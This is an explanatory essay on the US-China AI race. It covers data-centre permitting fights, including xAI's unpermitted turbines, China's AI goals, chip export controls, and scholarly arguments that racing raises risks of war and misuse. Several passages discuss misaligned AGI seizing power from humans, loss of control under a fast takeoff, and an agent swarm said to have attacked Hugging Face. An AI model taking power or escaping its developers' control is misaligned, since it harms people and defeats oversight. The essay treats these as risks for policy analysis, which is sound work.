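In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. It asked the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year. Anthropic tied its request more closely to a timeline. In March 2025, it told the White House that it expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. Both companies would be among the main customers for the power, so their forecasts supported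 a request for something they needed anyway.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and boasts that this took 122 days. It built this quickly partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite Protests, Elon Musk Secures Air Permit for xAI*. xAI ran as many as 35 of them without pollution controls, as Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*.

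The Clean Air Act generally requires a permit before a company builds or runs a plant like this. The county health department let xAI use the turbines under an exemption for equipment that stays in one place for no more than 364 days. In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. xAI told the television station WREG that its emissions controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

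The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a local group appealed. After a seven-hour hearing in December 2025, the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one, the Tri-State Defender reported. It found the dispute moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* records that several board members had serious concerns about the health department's decisions. Three weeks later, the EPA said that even temporary turbines need permits. The law center represents the NAACP, so its timeline is one side's account.

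By then xAI had repeated the method across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a plant powers its second data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that it wouldn't need permits for turbines that sat on trailers and would leave within a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running at least 27 turbines there, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. In July, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) cited regulators' emails showing a much larger number. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

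Nobody seems to have published measurements of the plant's pollution. In its complaint, the NAACP estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. By October, its lawyers were saying the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons, along with over 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde. At the complaint's rate per turbine, 59 turbines would emit about 3,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, so the additional turbines explain only part of the increase.

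In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss it. The department argued that the data centre was critical to the economy and the military, and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). The department was defending a state's right to decide, although it had sued to overturn a state's decision in Colorado. The legal questions are different, but both positions helped AI companies.

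The department's later filings rely more on current military use than on a future race. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) quotes a claim that xAI's model Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Such military use gives companies a strong reason to build before they have permission. Before the data centre existed, officials could have told xAI to fit pollution controls or wait. Once the military depended on it, the government could describe a lawsuit over permits as a threat to national security. However, the NAACP wants the turbines off only until xAI gets the permits, so the dispute is not a simple choice between clean air and military needs.

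The courts have so far rejected the government's argument. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Justice Department could take part in the case but could not end it by itself. Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, quotes her in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) as finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would allow this. The department asked again four days later, this time relying on the president's constitutional authority to enforce the law. On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she accepted that the state had told xAI it was exempt but held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules.

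xAI has done better with Mississippi's regulators. After a hearing on 9 and 10 November, the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The company could still owe fines for the unpermitted turbines, and *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) describes a separate dispute over water. Residents have also sued over noise.

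The maximum fine under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, or 0.2% of the price of a $20 billion data centre, which a company in a hurry could treat as a fee. If the court counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, a significant expense even for xAI.

The Memphis permit took roughly six months from application to approval. If xAI had waited for approval before building, the first Colossus would have taken more than twice as long. The time saved helped xAI mainly against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it is much less clear that the United States gained anything over China.

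### Is the hurry justified?

American permits can be slow. Developers of the SunZia power line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting approval. Full environmental reviews took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, longer than Hassabis now expects AGI to take. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* describes the process as expensive and slow. The law firm advises companies on permits, but many environmentalists also want quicker approvals for clean energy.

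Power is also scarce. New plants often wait about five years to connect to the grid, and manufacturers of large gas turbines have years of orders to fill. Shortening environmental reviews does little to reduce that backlog. China's faster building is an awkward example for this administration because more than 80% of the capacity China added in 2024 was wind and solar.

A short deadline favours some of these measures much more than others. Keeping an existing coal plant open provides electricity immediately, so it would be one of the more useful measures if AGI were two years away. A new gas plant might not open until after the deadline and could then run for 30 years or more. If the forecast was wrong, customers and neighbours would still be living with the plant in the 2050s. Trump's permitting order provides for wildlife consultations covering the next ten years of construction, which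 is sensible planning for a growing industry but suggests that officials don't expect the race to end soon.

Other electricity customers are already paying for part of the rush to build data centres. The independent market monitor for PJM, the largest American grid operator, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power supplies for 2025–26 to data centres. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million residents of PJM's region, though businesses pay part of it. Trump has promised that rich technology companies will make "massive contributions to communities", and said that people should oppose data centres only if they want to be "backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

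Preventing a dictatorship from dominating the world might justify those drawbacks, but officials would need to show that a particular exemption affects who wins the AI race. The orders don't require this. A data centre qualifies because of its size or cost, and no one has to estimate how many weeks the exemption saves or whether those weeks matter.

### Do these measures affect AI safety?

Most of these rule changes affect only how fast companies can build data centres. A company that gets a permit quickly can still test its models as carefully as before, and could use the extra computers for safety research. Dropping an environmental review is therefore different from dropping a safety test, although people defend both in similar terms. Faster building might still bring AGI sooner, which would leave less time to prepare.

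The permitting order did remove one safety requirement tied to building data centres. It cancelled an order that Joe Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Biden had accepted much of the race argument and also offered federal land for AI data centres in the name of American leadership, but he required developers on that land to arrange clean power and assess their models for national security risks.

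The campaign against state laws matters more, because Congress has not passed a general law on catastrophic risks from AI and the binding American rules come mainly from states, such as California's SB 53. Trump told his advisers that the federal law they proposed should leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety and government purchases of AI, but he did not list laws on catastrophic risk. The original FRONTIER Act would also restrict states in the areas SB 53 covers, though it would impose federal duties instead. A good federal law could be better than fifty different state laws, but Trump's order attacks the state laws before there is anything to replace them.

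So far, the order has not stopped states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, about a week after Trump signed the order. The Action Plan also recommended research on how to understand and control AI, and federal testing of frontier models for security risks. The administration evidently doesn't see all safety work as an obstacle, but it has been much more willing to recommend it than to require it.

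### The same argument in Britain and the EU

Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched an AI plan in January 2025 by saying the country had to move fast "to win the global race". The plan created AI growth zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and power. His party had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers kept putting off the legislation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

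The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris the same month that the AI race was "far from being over". She argued that Europe must hurry because it can still catch up, not because someone is about to win. In April the Commission set out to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and simplify permits. That November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal left in place the act's duties for developers of the most powerful models, which had taken effect that August.

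## Is China racing to build AGI first?

American officials and companies that invoke an AI race nearly always name China as the rival. The case for haste depends on China trying to build AGI first, or being likely to start soon. If neither is true, the United States can slow down without letting a dictatorship win, and its AI companies are mostly racing each other. In a trust dilemma, where each side races only if it expects the other to, a mistaken belief that China is racing could start a race.

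China could instead be following closely without trying to come first. Suppose it is seven months behind and American companies pause for three months. If Chinese developers rely entirely on their own discoveries, the American lead falls to four months. If they mostly reproduce what American models can already do, they start to run out of things to copy, and the lead falls by less.

### Signs of a race

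The chief executives of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in the state-run Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*), two Chinese models released in summer 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, "landed close to the US capability frontier".

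The Chinese state supports the AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment. It also cites a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In its latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China also has an advantage in electricity. Tran (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that China has twice as much energy as the United States.

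A government that only wanted a strong AI industry would also do most of this. The sums are also small by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate of $285.9 billion for American private investment in AI. Comparisons of private investment understate China's effort because much of its funding comes from the state, but nobody has found a Chinese AGI project on anything like that scale.

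In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

### What does the Chinese government want?

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made many countries richer without giving permanent control to the first country that had them. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which it would need to do in a serious state-led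 attempt at AGI.

Chinese AI companies face heavier regulation than their foreign rivals, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Beijing may also have limited the chips they can buy. When Chinese AI executives complained about chip shortages in January 2026, one analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). If Beijing expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years, it would presumably want every chip it could get, but it might hold its companies back if it were more concerned about depending on American suppliers.

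Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the fullest case that China isn't racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, believe that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

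*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three co-authors, examines who benefits from the story of an AI race with China. A Transformer article by one of the four, based largely on the paper, describes technology companies citing the threat of China when they ask for military contracts, looser rules and more data centres. In 2024, for example, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". This history is a reason to check such claims, but it doesn't prove them false, because a company can also profit from a true warning.

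In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. But they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so these studies are less independent of each other than they look. None of them can rule out a secret programme.

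If China changes course, the first sign might be in how it treats its best models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers needed to run them, which would be odd if China saw those models as a decisive weapon. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, company leaders said the government was not pressing them to stop publishing weights. However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models.

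Official plans are an imperfect guide to what companies will do. Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction", yet American companies are competing to build it. Chinese companies could do the same without instructions from the state. So far, a shortage of computing power seems to have restrained them more than a lack of ambition.

### How China responded to calls for a slowdown

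Chinese commentators treated Amodei's September call for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back. They had some reason to, because in the same essay he urged the United States to tighten chip export controls and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic's six-week delay in November is some evidence against his claim.

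Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific, criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for countries to develop AI together. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks American ones were reporting and should build faster. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit from faster building, but Xu may also be right that a developer with weaker models sees fewer warning signs.

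At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior Chinese advisers rejected an AI slowdown, two days after Amodei and Altman published essays describing how their companies had slowed some work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes the advisers' remarks, which the South China Morning Post reported the next day. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and wanted restrictions only on systems that could go beyond their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a few company chiefs. He proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements that leave room for new technology.

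Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, was more worried. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and as a leading figure in the country's AI safety association.

These remarks show that influential people in China are unwilling to slow down at the request of American companies, which makes it harder for Amodei to argue that China would join a slowdown voluntarily. But refusing to slow down is different from trying to beat a rival, and nobody in the remarks Faisal reports argued that China must reach AGI before the United States. Gao's reason for continuing was development, which would apply even if China had no competitor.

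The speakers advise the government but don't decide its policy. The state news agency Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covers speeches about law, universities and cooperation but doesn't mention the rejection of a slowdown. Beijing would probably have included the rejection in that report if it had wanted to send Washington a message. Gao's exception for AI that can change its own objectives also leaves something to negotiate about, since such AI is close to what Amodei fears from recursive self-improvement.

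### How large is the American lead?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies made every model that set a new record on it between 2023 and the end of 2025. The best Chinese models were on average seven months behind, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

People often confuse this gap between countries with the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that from January to about May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The two gaps overlap because the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are both open-weight.

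If the best open-weight model is Chinese, China is no further behind the United States than that model is, and it is closer if a closed Chinese model is better. These comparisons cover only models the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and if Chinese companies have fewer of these, the true American lead is longer.

Converting scores into months also requires some judgement. Epoch AI's four-month gap was equal to 8 points on its index. In a separate analysis, the group found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which 8 points would take almost seven months. The estimates differ partly because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 explains that the estimate depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next better American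 one, the next worse one, or a smooth line through them all.

Stanford's much-quoted figure, that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, is even harder to interpret. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) gives the gap as 39 points. The ratings are based on which of two answers people prefer, and a 39-point lead means people choose the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. Most people asking everyday questions would hardly notice the difference, but the same two models might differ much more on a week of research.

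The lead is larger on some tests than on others. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. A model that is months behind can still have dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

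China leads in robotics, while the United States leads in software and AI agents, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). The largest American advantage is in computing power. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that executives at a Beijing summit in January 2026 estimated American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times as large as China's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

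Yao Shunyu was more optimistic at the same event. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he thought Chinese teams could catch up quickly once somebody had shown that a method worked, as they had with electric cars. That would make China a fast follower, which weakens the case for racing. A Lawfare article similarly argues that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If so, American companies that go faster may reach AGI sooner without increasing their lead.

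### Do chip controls lengthen the lead?

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The idea is that a developer with less computing power can't run as many experiments or train models as large. China can build its own chips, but without the best equipment it makes fewer and worse ones. Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that total computing power is what counts, and that a country can make up for worse chips by using more of them only up to a point. The advantage of having more computing power could grow if AI takes over AI research, because a country with more of it could then run more automated researchers.

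Chinese developers say the chip controls hurt them. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us", and blaming the chip bans. Executives have a reason to exaggerate a shortage they want their government to fix, but their estimates of American computing power also support the claim.

The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. Four years after the controls began, they are still only months behind American ones. Supporters can answer that the gap would have closed without the controls, which nobody can test. Chinese companies have also learned to get more out of limited computing power, and the restrictions gave Beijing a stronger reason to build a chip industry that doesn't need American technology.

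Much of the dispute therefore depends on timelines. If AGI is two years away, slowing China now may be worthwhile even if it helps Chinese chipmakers in the long run. If AGI is 15 years away, the United States may be giving up sales and influence for an advantage that will run out before AGI arrives. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, and Nvidia, which sells them, calls the export controls "misguided". The Trump administration has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either.

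Critics also think the controls, which are meant to help the United States win a race with China, could provoke that race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that treating AI as a contest with a single winner raises the risk of conflict.

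So far, China seems to have responded mainly by trying to become self-sufficient in chips. That is a real drawback of the controls, but it isn't a crash programme for AGI. Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race has weakened advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed to the plan's opening claim that the United States was racing for global dominance, and said it made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

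## Does racing cause the dangers it is meant to prevent?

Advocates of racing want to prevent a hostile power from using superintelligence to force everyone else to obey it. Their critics answer that a technology strong enough to give one country that much power would also endanger the country that built it. If so, hurrying to build it could cause the war, disaster or dictatorship that the race was meant to prevent.

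Warnings that racing could itself create danger predate the present race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They also examined the risks of merely talking about AI as a race. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the defence think tank CNAS, argued that a perceived race that led everyone to deploy unsafe AI was a greater danger to countries than falling behind. More recent critics go further by arguing that racing advocates' own beliefs about superintelligence count against racing.

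### What racers have to assume

Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. A state that didn't understand this advantage would have no reason to race, so its rivals wouldn't need to beat it.

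Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the argument for racing: AGI is near, controlling it first is decisive, somebody else is racing or probably will, and a country's security depends on who wins. They leave out the claim that the racer would use AGI better than its rival, because they ask only what is in a country's own interest. If racing is bad even for the winner, it doesn't matter which country has the better intentions.

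Someone who expects AGI to be an ordinary, profitable technology can ignore most of this critique, but also has little reason to race.

### Would a rival let one country win?

A rival that expects superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a reason to sabotage the project, whether a government or a company runs it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rival might even consider a limited strike less dangerous than permanent subjection, despite a real but uncertain risk of nuclear retaliation.

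They consider three ways in which the United States could race without much risk of such an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might hide the project, which would be very difficult with data centres that large. Or China might decide not to attack because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but this would require a close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety work.

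This creates a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted a healthy lead so that the United States could spend part of it on alignment. A wide lead leaves the most time to be careful but also gives the rival the most reason to attack. Spying creates a similar problem, because the lead disappears if China can steal American research, and an attack becomes more tempting if it can't.

Rendall and colleagues agree that states have started wars because they feared a rival's growing power, but they give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. A strike might not destroy the other side's programme, and it's hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Nobody started a preventive war between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. But the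 United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A deliberate attack seems less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest, though the chance would rise if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A race could also lead to war by mistake. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure its AI, so two rivals might each enter a crisis believing they would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may shorten the time for military decisions and make hidden nuclear weapons easier to find. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would have to be ready to launch them sooner, even if its fear was mistaken. Militaries will adopt AI with or without a race to superintelligence, but a race leaves less time to negotiate agreements or calm a crisis.

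Rendall and colleagues draw a simpler warning from past arms races: a country can start one and lose. American models are months ahead of China's, and China doesn't appear to have a crash programme. If American haste persuaded Beijing to start one, the United States would face a fully committed competitor and could lose its modest lead.

A leap forward can also devalue the leader's earlier work. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made Britain's large fleet of older battleships nearly obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships at great expense, so racing can put a leader at risk of being overtaken without making it inevitable.

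### Could the winner control what it built?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the central objection to Amodei by asking why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

Katzke and Futerman argue, without estimating the chance of losing control, that the racers' own premise of a decisive strategic advantage implies a greater risk. Losing control would be worse, because a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. It would also be more likely. Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a fast takeoff, which leaves developers the least time to check that their methods of control still work.

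The claim about consequences is close to true by definition, but the claim about likelihood is more open to dispute, because a technology can be dangerous to its owner without being hard to control. The American nuclear arsenal could destroy the United States, yet the government has kept control of it for eighty years. The critics can answer that a warhead doesn't make plans, whereas a superintelligence useful enough to win a war would have to act on its own. Whether people could still control it depends on how hard alignment is, which can't be determined by arguing about strategy.

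Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, they have half as much time. Safety research needs advanced models, which some people give as a reason to go faster, but researchers also need time to study those models.

Much safety research also assumes that developers can stop. A test that detects a dangerous model achieves little if the company or government feels it must go ahead anyway, as OpenAI did when it restarted its hacking evaluations in July. Racing therefore reduces the usefulness of some of the safety work that developers still do.

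Amodei accepts much of this argument. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He now believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. But he wants to gain the extra time through coordination that preserves the American lead.

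The best reason to want a lead is that a leader can take more precautions without falling behind, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader must also want to use its lead for precautions, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. The administration has since obtained voluntary promises of outside audits, which shows some interest but doesn't commit it to giving up any of the lead for precautions.

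### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five catastrophic risks, where a catastrophe is something that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Even perfect alignment would deal with only one of these risks.

- Misaligned AGI takes power from humans.
- People who control an aligned AGI use it to dominate or harm everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI.
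- Rapid advances cause one disruption after another until society can't recover.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions to AI, because their competitors do, that they lose control without any system disobeying.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five dangers has an independent 4% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then 18.5%. Solving alignment completely, with nothing else changed, would lower it only to 15.1%. The real risks probably aren't independent, and aligned AI might help people deal with the other dangers. But preventing a war or deciding who may use AGI also requires laws and negotiations, which faster AI research does little to speed up.

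The leaders of the country that wins the race could also misuse its AI. Advocates of racing usually want to protect liberal democracy from an authoritarian China. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it power over their fellow citizens. To prevent a coup, the system's makers would have to build it to refuse illegal orders and decide which principles should override their own instructions. In a race, they would make that decision quickly, in secret and without public input.

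Racers can reply that an American project is still the better gamble, because it might end in dictatorship while a Chinese project would start under one. Superintelligence might also let an authoritarian government watch and manipulate people so effectively that nobody could ever overthrow it. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable. It is a strong reason to care who controls superintelligence, but it favors a rushed American project over a slower one that Congress and the courts could oversee only if the slower one would lose the race.

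### Would the first to build AGI dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is dangerous even if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and they also question whether the winner would gain one. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no great advantage over one at level 29. Being first would then be worth little unless the leader was far ahead.

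Gaining a lead wide enough to dominate rivals may be difficult when they can steal or copy the leader's models. Recursive self-improvement could create such a lead, but it would also make the AI harder to control, and a government that loses control of its AI can't use it to dominate rivals.

These doubts reduce the reward for racing, but they also weaken some of the earlier objections. If coming first doesn't bring dominance, a rival has less reason to go to war, and a single misaligned system may be less able to defeat everyone. The critics therefore can't count the full danger of a decisive strategic advantage while assuming that it probably won't happen. Their argument still works against anyone who cites total dominance as the reason to hurry but treats AGI as an ordinary technology when asked about the risks.

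### Does a rival race because we do?

If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, American restraint would avoid few of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case. They think the case is unrealistic, because a country's conduct affects what its rival believes. By racing, the United States would suggest that it wanted to dominate China and that an agreement was impossible, and so might provoke the Chinese race it feared.

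Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One country takes a step to protect itself, others see a threat and respond, and everyone ends up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring this dilemma when he urges democracies to stay ahead of China.

Someone who favors racing can accept that the dilemma exists but doubt that restraint would end it. China's government wants advanced AI for its economy, and some Chinese companies want AGI for its own sake. In his January essay, Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, given how valuable AI is and how hard an agreement would be to enforce. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. But even if China refuses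 to stop building useful AI, it might not want to take large risks to reach superintelligence first. The American choice about whether to race matters most if China doesn't want to take those risks, and there is reasonable evidence that it doesn't.

Even a rival willing to agree to restraint might cheat. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections needn't be perfect if both sides have much more to gain from restraint than from a race. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the state valued mutual restraint at 10 instead of 3, it would need to be only 20% sure.

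Katzke and Futerman also expect the enormous data centres needed for superintelligence to be easy to see and to tell apart from civilian ones. This was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. By late 2026, companies that serve ordinary customers were also using AI to help build its successors, and an inspector who could tell the two activities apart would probably learn valuable secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that better algorithms could allow smaller, less visible projects to build superintelligence.

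### How the chance of losing control changes the answer

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational country builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to build it and estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it does. It estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. Because it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control, it chooses the 10% risk.

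A small change in the estimated risk of losing control of advanced AI can determine whether it is better to build it or hold back. Suppose American leaders think Chinese dominance would be half as bad as losing control, China would run the same risk of losing control, and there is a 20% chance that China builds if America holds back. If the harm from losing control is set at 1 and the risk is 15%, building has an expected harm of 0.15. Holding back has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.115, so it is better to hold back. At a risk of 5%, the expected harm is 0.05 from building and 0.105 from holding back, so it is better to build.

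The table extends the example. It gives the highest chance of losing control at which building is still the better choice.

| Chance the rival builds it if we hold back | Rival's dominance is as bad as losing control | Half as bad | One-tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% |

Expert estimates of 5% and 15% are both easy to find. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. It uses 15% for the wider risk of catastrophe, partly because 38% to 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Two people with the same values and the same view of China could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they trust different estimates.

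The bottom row shows why advocates of racing insist that somebody will build AGI anyway. If a rival is 90% likely to do so, even a terrible risk can seem worth taking. But if holding back would reduce that chance from 90% to 60%, the highest acceptable risk in the middle column falls from 82% to 43%. The calculation leaves out war and harm to democracy, which count against building, and the benefits of AGI, which count in favour. It also leaves out the option of building more slowly, which might lower the risk of losing control without giving up the lead.

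Roussel and colleagues model a choice between racing and pausing temporarily to maximise safety. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They score a safe victory as 1 and, if the winner takes all, a rival's safe victory as 0. For two evenly matched states, the settings in their first example imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.

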